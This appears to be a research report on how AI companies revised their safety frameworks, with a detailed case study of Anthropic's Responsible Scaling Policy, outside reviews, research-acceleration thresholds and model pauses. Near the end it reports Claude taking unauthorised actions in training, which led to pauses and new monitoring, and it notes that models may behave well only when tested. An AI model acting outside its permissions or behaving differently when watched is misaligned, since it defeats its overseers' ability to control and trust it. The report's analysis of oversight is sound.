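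Employees who stay have reasons to keep quiet. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) cites research on how shared rewards can encourage groups to be dishonest, and suggests that a rise in an AI company's value could be such a reward. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026 for reasons the researchers dispute, and this may also have made others more careful about speaking out.

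But some employees who stay agree with those who leave. Huamani reported that two people still working at Anthropic publicly agreed with Coxon. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) described those who endorsed the warning as key staff. Current and former employees also signed a 2024 open letter asking for a "right to warn" the public, according to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025).

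Collections of insider cases have a further bias. AIWI reviewed more than 70 cases, published 22 and did not ask the companies for comment. It reports that all six of its named whistleblowers brought about some change at their companies, but people whose warnings achieved nothing are less likely to become well known. Successful safety work is also easy to miss because, as Metcalf and colleagues point out, companies rarely talk about products they decided not to launch.

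Teams that test for catastrophic risk may be in a stronger position than the ethics teams in these studies. Many of Ali and colleagues' interviewees had no formal power over launches, whereas a safety framework can require tests and safeguards before a launch. Leaders of AI companies also talk about catastrophe far more than most technology executives talked about fairness in 2019. But a team trying to prevent a catastrophe has no equivalent of the biased decisions that a fairness team can often count in existing products. Its influence therefore depends heavily on whether the company follows the framework's requirements when they would delay or block a launch.

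## Counting the changes in AI companies' safety frameworks

A framework can give a safety team more influence only while its requirements stay in place, and the company can rewrite it. Zhu compared successive versions of the frameworks to see which commitments had changed, then checked how much of the change each company had disclosed to readers.

### What Zhu counted

The collection contains 43 versions of the frameworks from all twelve companies that have published one, and nine related documents. It also includes every changelog, marked-up comparison or announcement in which a company described a revision. Seven companies had issued a second numbered or dated version: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and the South Korean internet company Naver. The other five had no changes to count, but a framework may also stay the same because nobody has looked at it since publication,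 so the lack of changes doesn't show that these companies were keeping their promises.

Companies sometimes edited a framework without changing its version number. In March 2025 Meta deleted the words "match or" from the statement of what its framework covered, but still called the document version 1.1. The framework no longer covered models that only matched the most capable existing ones.

Zhu's unit is the commitment, meaning any statement in which a company commits itself to a practice, from "we must" down to "we may". For each commitment in an earlier version, Zhu looked for the passage on the same matter in the next version and recorded one of five outcomes:

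- retained, with no material change;
- strengthened;
- weakened;
- removed;
- relocated, so that it survives only in another document or among non-binding recommendations.

A commitment with no predecessor counts as added. A change is material if it affects what the commitment covers, what triggers it, who must act, how strong the obligation is, what the company will disclose, or what follows from a test result. Changing "we will" to "we may" is therefore material, but rewording a sentence without changing its strength is not.

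### How much companies leave out of their own accounts

For each material change, Zhu asked whether someone who read only the company's account of the revision would learn that the commitment had changed, and in which direction. A reader would have learned this from Meta's change log, which gave both the old and the new rule for high-risk models. Microsoft decided to discuss its framework less often but wrote only of "adjusting" the schedule, so Zhu classed that change as partially announced. OpenAI promised in its first framework to "continue to enable external research and government access". The 2025 version leaves outside testing to the company's discretion, and OpenAI did not mention this in any of the twelve items in its change log, so Zhu classed the change as silent.

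Zhu traced twelve revisions in detail. xAI made four of them and published no account of any. The other eight contained 392 material changes, of which companies announced 140, partially announced 134 and left 118 silent. If M is the number of material changes, P the number partially announced and S the number left silent, the silent revision rate has two forms:

- strict rate = (S + P) / M = (118 + 134) / 392 = 252 / 392, or 64 percent
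- lenient rate = S / M = 118 / 392, or 30 percent

The 34-percentage-point difference is the share of changes that companies partially announced. If a company says only that it changed its "procedural commitments", readers know roughly where to look, but they still have to compare the two versions to find out what the company no longer promises.

Both rates depend on how finely one divides the text. If a company changes five commitments in one section and says nothing about that section, this can count as five silent changes or one silent section. When Zhu counted sections instead, the strict rate fell to 49 percent and the lenient rate to 20 percent.

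Longer explanations were not reliably more informative. Anthropic's account of version 3.0, at about 14,000 words, omitted 67 percent of the changes on the strict reading. Google DeepMind's 358-word account of its version 3.1 omitted 48 percent.

Anthropic has also published a redline, a copy of the document with every edit marked, for five of its smaller revisions. Zhu gives these a silent rate of zero, which is generous. In the one redlined revision that Zhu traced, the redline marked all five material changes, but for two of them a reader could not tell whether the commitment had become stronger or weaker. Those two would count as partially announced under the rule used for other accounts.

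### More weakening than strengthening

| Revision | Date of new version | Changed commitments that became weaker | New commitments | Silent changes (strict) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | October 2024 | 47 of 57 | 22 | 56% |
| OpenAI beta to 2 | April 2025 | 30 of 32 | 10 | 57% |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | September 2025 | 17 of 23 | 8 | 75% |
| Microsoft 1 to 2026 version | February 2026 | 9 of 13 | 8 | 86% |
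| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | February 2026 | 56 of 60 | 26 | 67% |
| Meta 1.1 to 2 | April 2026 | 11 of 24 | 57 | 67% |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | April 2026 | 6 of 16 | 11 | 48% |
| Naver 2024 to 2.0 | July 2026 | 11 of 15 | 9 | 71% |
| xAI, four revisions | February 2025 to June 2026 | 43 of 66 | 22 | No account |

Across all twelve revisions, companies materially changed 306 existing commitments and weakened, removed or relocated 230 of them, or 75 percent. The earlier versions contained 536 commitments in total, so companies weakened, removed or relocated about 43 percent of them, strengthened 14 percent, and left the rest as strong as before. They seldom removed a commitment outright. In the eight revisions with an account, they weakened 148 commitments, removed 31 and relocated 8.

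The 75 percent figure depends partly on two of Zhu's rules. Zhu counts a commitment as weakened if it became stronger in one respect and weaker in another, and without these mixed cases the share is 70 percent. Zhu also counts the 173 new commitments separately. If each of them counted as a strengthening, weakenings would be 48 percent of all material changes. That would probably overstate how much the companies strengthened their commitments, because a new commitment may say only that a company "may" do something. In addition, a third of the new commitments are in Meta's framework, and the number for Naver is too high because its 2024 framework survives in English only as a summary page.

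A larger problem is that the tally gives every commitment the same weight. Meta strengthened slightly more of its existing commitments than it weakened, but the weakened ones included its rule against releasing a high-risk model. The tally cannot show whether 13 improvements elsewhere made up for that.

Companies were also less open about weakening commitments than about strengthening them. On the strict reading, 130 of 187 weakenings (70 percent) were silent, compared with 28 of 54 strengthenings (52 percent), and the share was higher for weakenings in seven of the eight revisions. On the lenient reading, the shares were nearly equal, at 33 percent for weakenings and 30 percent for strengthenings. Companies therefore omitted both kinds of change entirely about equally often, but were more likely to be vague about a weakening.

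Zhu compares this with two theories of organisations. Vaughan's theory of structural secrecy would suggest that changelogs are incomplete only because their writers didn't know about every edit, in which case weakenings and strengthenings should be equally hard to find. Meyer and Rowan's account of decoupling fits better, because it predicts that organisations will display what outsiders approve of. Zhu does not infer that anyone meant to hide anything. The people who write a changelog may be more interested in what they have added.

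### How reliable the coding is

Zhu was the only person who coded the changes. Anthropic's Claude assisted with a first pass over all 710 entries. Zhu then reviewed 244 individually and accepted the other 466 after spot-checking 45 of them, which led to one correction.

Claude models also did the reliability checks, in which they repeated the first pass three times, recoded 249 disputed entries without seeing the earlier codes, and coded a sample of fifty. Their agreement shows that different Claude models apply Zhu's rules in much the same way, but it is weaker evidence that the codes are right, because related models may share the same mistakes. Anthropic, which develops Claude, also wrote two of the twelve revisions, including the one with the most material changes.

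The models agreed closely on whether a commitment had changed and in which direction, but much less on whether the company had announced the change. On that question, the two models that coded the sample scored about 0.6 against Zhu's codes, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Researchers usually require at least 0.667 for even tentative conclusions. Most of the disagreements were over whether a change was announced or only partially announced. The finding that companies are less open about weakenings depends on that distinction, so it is less secure than the finding that most changes were weakenings.

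The lenient rate also depends on judgement. It fell from 53 to 30 percent after Zhu re-examined the disputed entries, while the strict rate fell only from 67 to 64 percent. Nobody has calculated either rate for policies in another industry, so it is unclear whether 64 percent is unusual.

### The numbers that disappeared

If companies are escaping promises that bind them, rather than neglecting what they cannot measure, numbers should be the first thing to go. Zhu found that commitments about thresholds and triggers repeatedly lost a figure, and quotes the old and new wording of several:

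- Google DeepMind removed the figure "2x" from its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research in September 2025. The old threshold also covered a model that could be used in this way, while the new one requires that someone has used it.
- Anthropic had promised a full assessment when a model reached four times the "effective compute" of the last one assessed, a measure of training that allows for better algorithms. It dropped this trigger in February 2026 and now issues risk reports every three to six months.
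- xAI dropped its limit on dishonesty, a rate below one in two on the MASK benchmark, in June 2026. It replaced this with unspecified "acceptance criteria" for each risk.
- Naver had said that it would evaluate a system early if its performance increased sixfold. In July 2026 it replaced this with criteria based on how people use the system.

Simple neglect explains these losses poorly, because the numbers were the easiest parts of the commitments to see and compare. Escape is a better explanation, though it fits some cases better than others. It is plausible for xAI, because anyone with access to the company's models could run MASK and show that it had crossed its limit. Anthropic did nearly the opposite of escaping when it gave up a number based on effective compute, which outsiders could not easily measure, and adopted a schedule for risk reports, which they can easily check.

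The companies could have made all four changes in good faith, after learning that their old criteria were flawed. A model that lies slightly less than half the time on one test is not obviously safe to release, so xAI may have dropped a bad criterion. Google DeepMind's "2x" was only an example, and the speed of research is hard to measure. Multiples of computing power are a poor measure of progress when models also improve through work done after the main training run. Anthropic had already acknowledged in its old policy that it had no precise metric for such improvements.

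But a company that has learned something can say what it learned. Naver announced that it had replaced its performance criterion. Google DeepMind said that it had "sharpened" its definitions, although it had removed a figure. Anthropic described the new schedule without mentioning that it had dropped the old trigger, and xAI gave no explanation.

Some of the commitments explicitly take competitors into account. The 2025 version of OpenAI's framework lets the company adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable ones, and OpenAI said so in its change log. Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework lets the company consider risk relative to competitors when making decisions about deployment. Anthropic said version 3.0 of its framework was partly a move to promises it could realistically keep on its own.

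These examples show that companies sometimes remove numerical commitments, but not how often, because Zhu does not report how many they kept or how many new ones they added.

### Whether unmeasurable commitments erode faster

The published tables do not show whether commitments that are hard to measure weaken faster than others. They list the number of material changes by subject, including 86 in governance, 69 in thresholds and triggers, and 20 in third-party involvement. They don't show how many commitments on each subject could have changed, and they count additions as changes. Governance may have the most changes only because frameworks contain many governance commitments. Subject is also a poor guide to how measurable a commitment is, since a disclosure commitment might be a promise to report by a set date or a general promise to be open.

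The missing totals matter because commitments without a number or a date could make up most of the eroded ones and still have eroded at a lower rate. Suppose that 200 of the 536 earlier commitments contained a number or a date, and that 100 of these eroded. The other 130 eroded commitments would then come from the 336 that contained neither. The erosion rate would be 50 percent for commitments with a number or a date and 39 percent for the rest.

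Zhu has released the whole coding sheet, with the old and new text of every commitment, so other researchers could find the real figures:

1. Take the commitments from the earlier versions and hide what happened to them.
2. Have at least two people label each one from its old wording alone. The labels should record whether outsiders could check it, whether staff could measure it, roughly what it would cost to keep, and whether any number in it triggers an obligation or only describes an activity.
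3. Reveal the outcomes and divide the number weakened, removed or relocated by the total for each label.
4. Compare commitments within the same revision, because some companies rewrote far more than others.

If neglect explains why companies drop commitments, the drop rate should be highest for those that staff could not measure, and if cost explains it, the rate should be highest for the expensive ones. If escape explains it, the rate should be highest for commitments in which a number that outsiders could check triggered an obligation. Learning does not clearly predict which type would have the highest rate, so researchers would have to judge the reasons that companies gave.

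The sample is large enough to detect big differences. If half the commitments were measurable, researchers would have about an 80 percent chance of detecting a 12-percentage-point gap in erosion rates between measurable and unmeasurable commitments. The chance would be lower in practice, because changes within one revision tend to be correlated.

Weakening is easier to notice in a precise commitment than in a vague one. A change from six months to twelve is obvious, but readers may disagree about whether "robust" is weaker than "strong". Precise commitments would therefore appear to weaken faster even if they did not. Counting only removals would reduce this problem but leave far fewer cases.

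### What scores of companies measure and miss

Three other groups of researchers have scored companies at a single point in time. Their scores show how much a company promises or discloses, but not whether it used to promise more. Stelling and colleagues scored the text of the frameworks. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) looked for public evidence that companies had kept eight promises they made to the US government, mostly in 2023. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on extreme risks from AI, grades companies' safety practices more broadly in its *AI Safety Index* (2026).

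| | Stelling and colleagues | Wang and colleagues | Future of Life Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 12 | 16 | 9 |
| Evidence | Published frameworks | Companies' own publications to the end of 2024 | Public sources and a company survey, to 3 June 2026 |
| Method | 65 weighted criteria | 30 yes-or-no indicators | Seven reviewers' grades, informed by 37 indicators |
| Highest | Anthropic, 34% | OpenAI, 83% | Anthropic, 2.66 (C+) |
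| Lowest | Cohere, 8% | Apple, 13% | Mistral, 0.33 (F) |

The results from Stelling and colleagues help separate what is hard to measure from what companies have not done. On analysing and evaluating risk, which includes setting measurable thresholds, even a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 39 percent. Difficulty of measurement could explain that low score. On governance, such a company would have scored 75 percent, but the median company scored 20. Companies were therefore furthest behind their peers on matters such as internal audit, where seven of the twelve scored zero. Outsiders can easily check whether a framework provides for an audit, and other industries have long experience of audits, so the gap cannot be explained by companies neglecting what they cannot measure.

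These scores measure whether a commitment is present, not how good it is or whether the company keeps it. The criteria also come from a risk-management proposal that some of the same researchers helped write. The scores go out of date when a company issues a new version of its framework, as Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Naver and xAI did between December 2025 and July 2026.

Companies in the White House study scored 53 percent on average, but only 17 percent on protecting model weights, where 11 of the 16 scored zero. Wang and colleagues gave a zero whenever they found no adequate public evidence, and a company may have good reason not to publish details of its security. Some signatories also largely don't develop models. The low score therefore shows only that outsiders could not verify whether companies kept the promise.

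A high score in that study can also mislead. The study turned the promise to empower trust and safety teams into a yes-or-no question. OpenAI had the highest overall score, based on evidence up to the end of 2024. Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI that year and said his safety team had struggled to get computing power. The study used only companies' own publications, so it was unlikely to pick up a complaint like his.

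The Future of Life Institute's index does use journalism and reports from insiders, and unlike the other two studies, it appears regularly. In the July 2026 edition, the institute concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause if their models approached specified danger levels. It also found that thresholds were "rarely quantitative" and advised companies to make them measurable.

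According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, several of the reviewers share significant concerns about advanced AI. The reviewers chose their own weights for the indicators, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential. The index also drew on evidence from SaferAI, where Stelling and colleagues did their work, so the two assessments of frameworks are not fully independent. Mistral, which came last, objected that the index penalises companies whose customers can download a model and add their own safeguards.

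The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that its index, by focusing on practices it can document, may undervalue "crucial but hard-to-measure factors such as safety culture". If companies begin to care about their grades, the index could add to the pressure on them to prioritize practices that outsiders can document. For example, a company could raise its grade by publishing a whistleblowing policy, although reviewers mark companies down when they find evidence that practice falls short of the policy.

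### Legal duties to explain a revision

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies in full to developers that have used more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model and had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. They must review their framework at least once a year. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a company that makes a "material modification" must publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) points out that the law does not define "material modification".

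The European Union's code of practice requires slightly more. According to Zhu, companies that sign it must send each update to the EU's AI Office within five business days and explain in an accompanying changelog how and why the framework has changed.

A company can meet either duty without identifying every commitment it has weakened, because a justification explains why the framework changed and a changelog can describe the changes in a few general lines. Zhu proposes that companies should also have to list each material change and say whether it strengthens or weakens the framework. When the older text is gone, even a complete list is hard to check. Anthropic publishes a separate compliance document that lists changes across four versions, but the company has withdrawn the first three versions from its website.

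Companies have not become more open about their changes since SB 53 took effect. On the strict reading, 92 of 153 material changes (60 percent) were silent in the three revisions with an account from before 2026, compared with 160 of 239 (67 percent) in the five since then. This comparison is weak evidence about the law's effect, because the later group includes three companies that are not in the earlier one. For the two companies in both groups, the share of silent changes rose from 56 to 67 percent at Anthropic and fell from 75 to 48 percent at Google DeepMind.

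There is also no sign so far that the threat of fines has led companies to weaken many more commitments, which the escape explanation might predict. Before 2026, 78 percent of changed commitments became weaker, compared with 72 percent afterwards. Companies may have rewritten their frameworks in anticipation of the law, but xAI's revision of 30 December 2025, two days before the law took effect, does not fit that pattern because it weakened one commitment, strengthened three and added five.

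xAI's next revision, in June 2026, weakened 24 of the 34 existing commitments that it changed and dropped the limit on dishonesty. Zhu found no published account of it. If xAI meets the law's size tests and these changes were a material modification, California required a public justification by the end of July.

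## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, 2023 to 2026

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 19 September 2023. It grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each stricter than the last, and matched them to what a model could do. Anthropic described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, because it did not yet know what safeguards models at those levels would need. If its models became too capable for its existing safeguards, the company promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" until the safeguards were adequate.

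When Anthropic replaced this policy in 2026, it said it had hoped the promise would make staff treat safeguards as a condition for training and launching models, and would lead other companies to copy the policy (Anthropic, 2026). It had also hoped to use the evidence to persuade governments and rivals to act each time a model reached a threshold. It had recognised that a single company might be unable to provide some later safeguards and hoped that governments would be helping by then, so from the start the promise to pause depended partly on government action.

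### Missed deadlines and a narrower security rule

Anthropic (2026) lists the later versions on its policy page and admits some shortfalls. When version 2.0 replaced the original in October 2024, the company reported that it had finished one round of tests three days after its three-month deadline. It extended the interval to six months because, it said, rushed testers do worse work. It had also promised tests with a safety margin wide enough to cover a model trained with six times as much effective compute. In one area, it had not designed its tests to establish that margin, and it relied on rough predictions because its techniques could not predict the margin with confidence.

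The change to the margin looks like honest learning, because Anthropic had promised a measurement that it did not know how to make. The change to the deadline is harder to judge. More time may well improve the tests, but Anthropic had missed the old deadline by only three days, so it did not need three more months to comply.

Some revisions made the policy stricter or more precise. Version 2.1, in March 2025, added a threshold for models that could help state weapons programmes. But version 2.2, on 14 May 2025, narrowed the ASL-3 security standard. The standard already exempted Anthropic from defending against theft by highly sophisticated employees whom a foreign state had compromised. Version 2.2 extended the exemption to all sophisticated insiders, including a skilled employee who stole a model for money. Later that month, Anthropic applied ASL-3 safeguards for the first time.

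The escape explanation predicts that companies will loosen a rule just before it takes effect. But cost explains this change just as well, because defending a company against its own experts is expensive.

### The end of the promise to pause

Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026 and ended the general promise to pause. Semafor described the old rule as a "binary trigger" and the new system as more flexible. Anthropic now separates the measures it plans to take whatever its rivals do from a more demanding set that it recommends for the whole industry. It does not promise to follow the industry recommendations if its rivals don't.

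A narrower promise to delay remains. As TIME magazine described it when the policy came out, Anthropic will delay development if its own leaders judge both that the company is leading the AI race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. The promise can lapse when a rival catches up, even if the danger has not changed.

In April, version 3.1 made clear that Anthropic would "remain free to" pause development whenever it thought this appropriate. Any company has that freedom, whereas the original wording required Anthropic to pause under stated conditions.

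### How much the measurement problem explains

Anthropic gave three reasons for the change, and only one concerns measurement. The company could not tell whether its models had crossed some thresholds. It also said that governments had become less interested in AI safety and that one company might be unable to provide the strictest safeguards alone.

Anthropic did have difficulty measuring biological risk. Its models had begun to pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, which left the risk unclear. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

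The policy still worked in this "zone of ambiguity." When Anthropic could not rule out that a model needed ASL-3 safeguards, it applied them as a precaution, sooner than a strict reading of the policy required. It says the burden was reasonable.

Suppose Anthropic had instead had a perfect test, which showed that a new model needed protection from the world's best state hackers. RAND, a research organisation, has called that level of security "currently not possible", so under the old policy Anthropic would probably have had to stop. Better measurement would therefore have made the promise harder to keep, and the burden of keeping it explains the change better, on its own, than the ambiguity does. Semafor reported that one executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

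Measurement may still have mattered indirectly. Anthropic argues that its uncertainty weakened its case for asking governments and rivals to act. Clear evidence of danger might have led to a law that bound everyone, which would have made it easier for Anthropic to keep its promise. But Anthropic also says that governments were putting competitiveness and growth first, so clear evidence might not have been enough.

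The political climate had changed by November, after midterm elections in which many voters turned against AI. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then called for a law that could block the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. Such a law would resemble the promise Anthropic had given up in February, but it would bind everyone. His proposal is what we would expect if the company had mainly objected to being bound alone.

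A month earlier, though, Nathan Calvin and other policy researchers had criticised a draft federal bill that Anthropic supported. They said it would override stricter state laws and set a very high threshold for the government to stop a dangerous model, according to 新智元's *Anthropic CEO长文硬刚* (2026), a Chinese news report on the dispute. Amodei's November essay opposed most restrictions on state laws.

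### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

Calvin also accused Anthropic of quietly changing its safety commitments. Anthropic announced version 3.0 openly and explained its main change, but left out many of the smaller changes that Zhu counted. The company had always said it would revise the policy, and it withdrew the promise before publicly finding that a model had triggered a pause, so in that sense it did not break the promise.

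But such a promise is valuable mainly because it still applies when it becomes inconvenient. A board member quoted by Semafor compared the old approach to "tying [ourselves] to the mast", as Odysseus did so that he could not steer towards the Sirens.

The timing supports the critics. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic judged that its Claude Opus 4.6 model had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but said that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like. Crossing the threshold would have required a formal case that the company had dealt with the main risks of misalignment (AI systems pursuing goals their developers did not intend). Two weeks later, Anthropic issued version 3.0 of the policy. The company itself said it wanted to restructure the policy before its models reached the higher levels.

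In Anthropic's favour, it withdrew the promise openly when it could more easily have kept it and defined the missing ASL-4 and ASL-5 safeguards so loosely that it would always comply. Anthropic said it rejected this option because it would undermine the spirit of the policy. Outsiders would have found such loose definitions much harder to criticise than the withdrawal.

### Risk Reports and outside review

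In place of the promise, Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report should explain what Anthropic's models can do, how they could cause harm, which safeguards the company uses and how much risk remains. In some circumstances, outside experts must review the report with little or nothing blacked out. Version 3.2, in April, strengthened this arrangement by letting the Long-Term Benefit Trust request a review and approve the reviewers.

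Anthropic said these reports would "quantify risk", but its August *Risk Report* (2026) states its main conclusions in words. One is that severe, undetected misalignment affecting a model's behaviour generally is "very unlikely". The report also includes Claude's review of this assessment.

METR, the organisation that introduced safety frameworks, reviewed the section on AI research in Anthropic's risk report and had access to a private version of the report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models was low. But it thought it plausible that the models had already crossed an early-warning threshold, and that the public version understated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research.

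An outside expert therefore publicly disagreed with the company on an important point, something the 2023 policy's promise to pause had not guaranteed. But METR did not publish its review until 5 November, nearly four months after the 15 July cutoff for the report's assessment of the models. Anthropic released a newer model within days.

Readers also have to trust METR's judgement of evidence they cannot see. In a broader study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR stated that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose the removal.

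### The Roadmap

The new policy also requires a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. Anthropic calls the goals "nonbinding but publicly-declared" and grades its own progress towards them. Anthropic hopes the goals will motivate staff to improve safeguards, as it believes the old policy did.

One goal was to get better at finding jailbreaks, the tricks that make a model ignore its safeguards. Anthropic already ran bug bounties, which pay outsiders for finding jailbreaks. It promised that by 1 January 2027 its own method would find jailbreaks in its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons at least as well as all those outsiders together. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, Anthropic built an automated system and compared it with bug bounties it had run on its biological-weapons safeguards between April and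 September. It declared the goal complete on 6 October, 12 weeks early, and removed it from the Roadmap.

This goal had an unusually clear test, though not a purely numerical one. Anthropic had to judge which set of findings was "more substantial in aggregate", and it wrote the report that gave the result. The test was also easier than the underlying aim of staying ahead of attackers with a state's resources, although beating several hundred bounty hunters is a step toward that aim.

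About eight weeks later, Amodei said Anthropic had paused the release of new models because its classifiers, the systems that detect and block dangerous requests, were not yet good enough. The pause is consistent with the October result, since finding weaknesses does not fix them and more capable models need better protection. The red-teaming system may have helped reveal the problem. But anyone who had treated the completed goal as a measure of how well the safeguards worked would have been too optimistic.

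Anthropic had finished two other goals by April. It had launched several ambitious security research projects and written an internal report on how changing the way it keeps data might improve its safeguards. It was easy to tell when each goal was done. Anthropic replaced the goal of launching the projects with more detailed goals for running them, which should make it easier to judge whether the projects succeed.

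By contrast, Anthropic also set a goal of introducing "systematic measures to ensure Claude behaves according to its constitution". The constitution is Anthropic's published account of how the model should think and act. Anthropic can count the measures, but it has no comparable test of whether they ensure this behavior, and a model may behave well in tests and badly elsewhere. The company could therefore complete every measure without achieving the goal's purpose.

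The comparison fits the idea that goals with a clear end point get finished first. But Anthropic deliberately chose goals it thought achievable, and a goal without a clear end point can receive plenty of work and never be finished. A better test of neglect would compare the staff and computing power Anthropic gives each goal.

### When AI speeds up AI research

Anthropic's thresholds for AI research are an unusually clear example of a company making a condition more precise and still struggling to apply it. Anthropic worries that models that improve their successors could make progress too fast for people to control. In 2025 it had one threshold for a model that could fully automate entry-level research work and another for a model that could dramatically speed up progress. Version 3.0 referred to AI compressing two years of progress into one.

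Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either the pace at which AI capabilities improve or the productivity of researchers. In version 3.1, Anthropic said it meant the pace and that the clarification did not significantly change the policy, but the two readings can differ a great deal. Suppose the pace of progress is proportional to the square root of research effort multiplied by computing power. With the same computing power, doubling researchers' productivity would then multiply the pace by only about 1.41, and productivity would have to quadruple for the pace to double. The threshold Anthropic chose would therefore probably take longer to reach.

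By November 2026, the policy set out two ways to meet the threshold, which Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, explains. One is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is a doubling of the pace of progress, under several conditions:

- Anthropic must observe the doubling or expect it.
- It compares the pace both with what it would expect without much help from AI and with the fastest sustained progress it has seen without that help.
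- Automated research must plausibly account for a substantial part of the increase, as opposed to more staff or more computing power.
- If the trend continues, even greater acceleration must seem likely.

In August, Anthropic reported that its leading indicators pointed to less than a twofold acceleration. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private report. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold by 15 July.

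Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR's estimate for October was also about a factor of two, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3. That range runs from a modest acceleration well below the threshold to one far above it. With an estimate this uncertain, applying the rule still requires judgement, even though the threshold is a number. This supports what Anthropic had said in February about ambiguous thresholds.

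Anthropic announced its next decision in the paperwork for its share offering. On 2 November, it told investors that it might "imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, in a further amendment to its registration statement, which Zinner quotes, it disclosed that it had met the threshold. It based this decision on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. In its report on Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, Anthropic had concluded that this model did not meet the threshold, although it was uncertain.

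These statements are compatible because the policy allows Anthropic to act on expected progress. The rule is sensible because benchmark scores improve only after the research behind them is done, so a company that waits for the scores may recognise the acceleration too late. Anthropic also told investors that it had previously failed to notice a significant acceleration until after it happened.

Acting on a forecast is therefore more cautious but harder for outsiders to check. METR could examine data on past progress, but Anthropic's redactions kept it from publishing the company's forecasts for future models. The amendment does not specify which future models the company had in mind or how much acceleration it expected. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. Anthropic put the decision in a public filing, so it probably wasn't trying to hide it,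 but people who followed only its safety pages would have missed it.

Meeting the threshold did not trigger an automatic pause. Anthropic told investors it was "evaluating the implications". Its plans at this stage include recording all critical AI development, using AI to search those records for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people or models, and testing more systematically for misalignment. These safeguards could be valuable, but the new policy does not require the company to stop if they are late.

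### Models held back in 2026

Anthropic was holding back a powerful model while it weakened its written promise. Amodei said in his October reply to Calvin that the company had trained a model of its Mythos class by February, the month it dropped the general promise to pause. It gave a small group of partners access to the model, which they used to strengthen their defences against hacking. The public had to wait about four months for access.

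Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported that Anthropic had considered such models too dangerous to release, partly because they were so good at getting around cybersecurity defences. On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a similarly capable model with safeguards. It gave Mythos 5, a version without the strict biological and cyber safeguards, only to a small number of trusted organisations, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*.

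Anthropic probably lost a good part of its lead through the delay. The delay also shows that a company can remove a promise from its policy without immediately behaving worse. Brunsson's theory that strong words can compensate for weak action may apply in reverse here, since a company that is newly free to release a model can still choose not to, although outsiders could not have relied on that choice in advance.

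In August, Anthropic's position was that it did not need to pause its most capable models as long as it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). By 1 September, it had disclosed pausing some training environments after Claude took unauthorised actions. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that the company said it used the time to add real-time monitoring and strengthen the sealed-off systems in which it trains and tests models. The pauses were a response to Claude's actions rather than to a threshold in the policy.

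Later that month, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies must slow down so that safety work could keep up. Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's, whatever its rivals did. By the end of November, the evaluators included the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, the consulting firm Accenture and METR. Embedded evaluators can see things a company leaves out of a written report, including whether staff follow a safeguard when it slows them down.

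### What Anthropic paused in November

On 30 November, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) announced several separate restrictions, which news reports sometimes conflated. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reported a six-week delay to a model's release. Ortutay's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported a six-week delay to training, which matches Amodei's wording.

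| What Anthropic held back | Stated reason | How long |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining of its next model, the long first stage of training | To protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment | At least six weeks, from November to January |
| General release of new frontier models | Classifiers against misuse were not good enough for more capable models | Until the classifiers improve |
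| Full use of one frontier model inside the company | To continue testing and strengthen monitoring and controls | No date given |

Amodei said that no security or safety incident had prompted the delay in pretraining. He said Anthropic had decided to hold itself to a higher standard and might extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January. He did not say that the Responsible Scaling Policy required the delay.

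Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported that Anthropic had also already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models. The neglect explanation predicts the opposite, since much of this work is hard to measure and the company took people away from building models it can sell.

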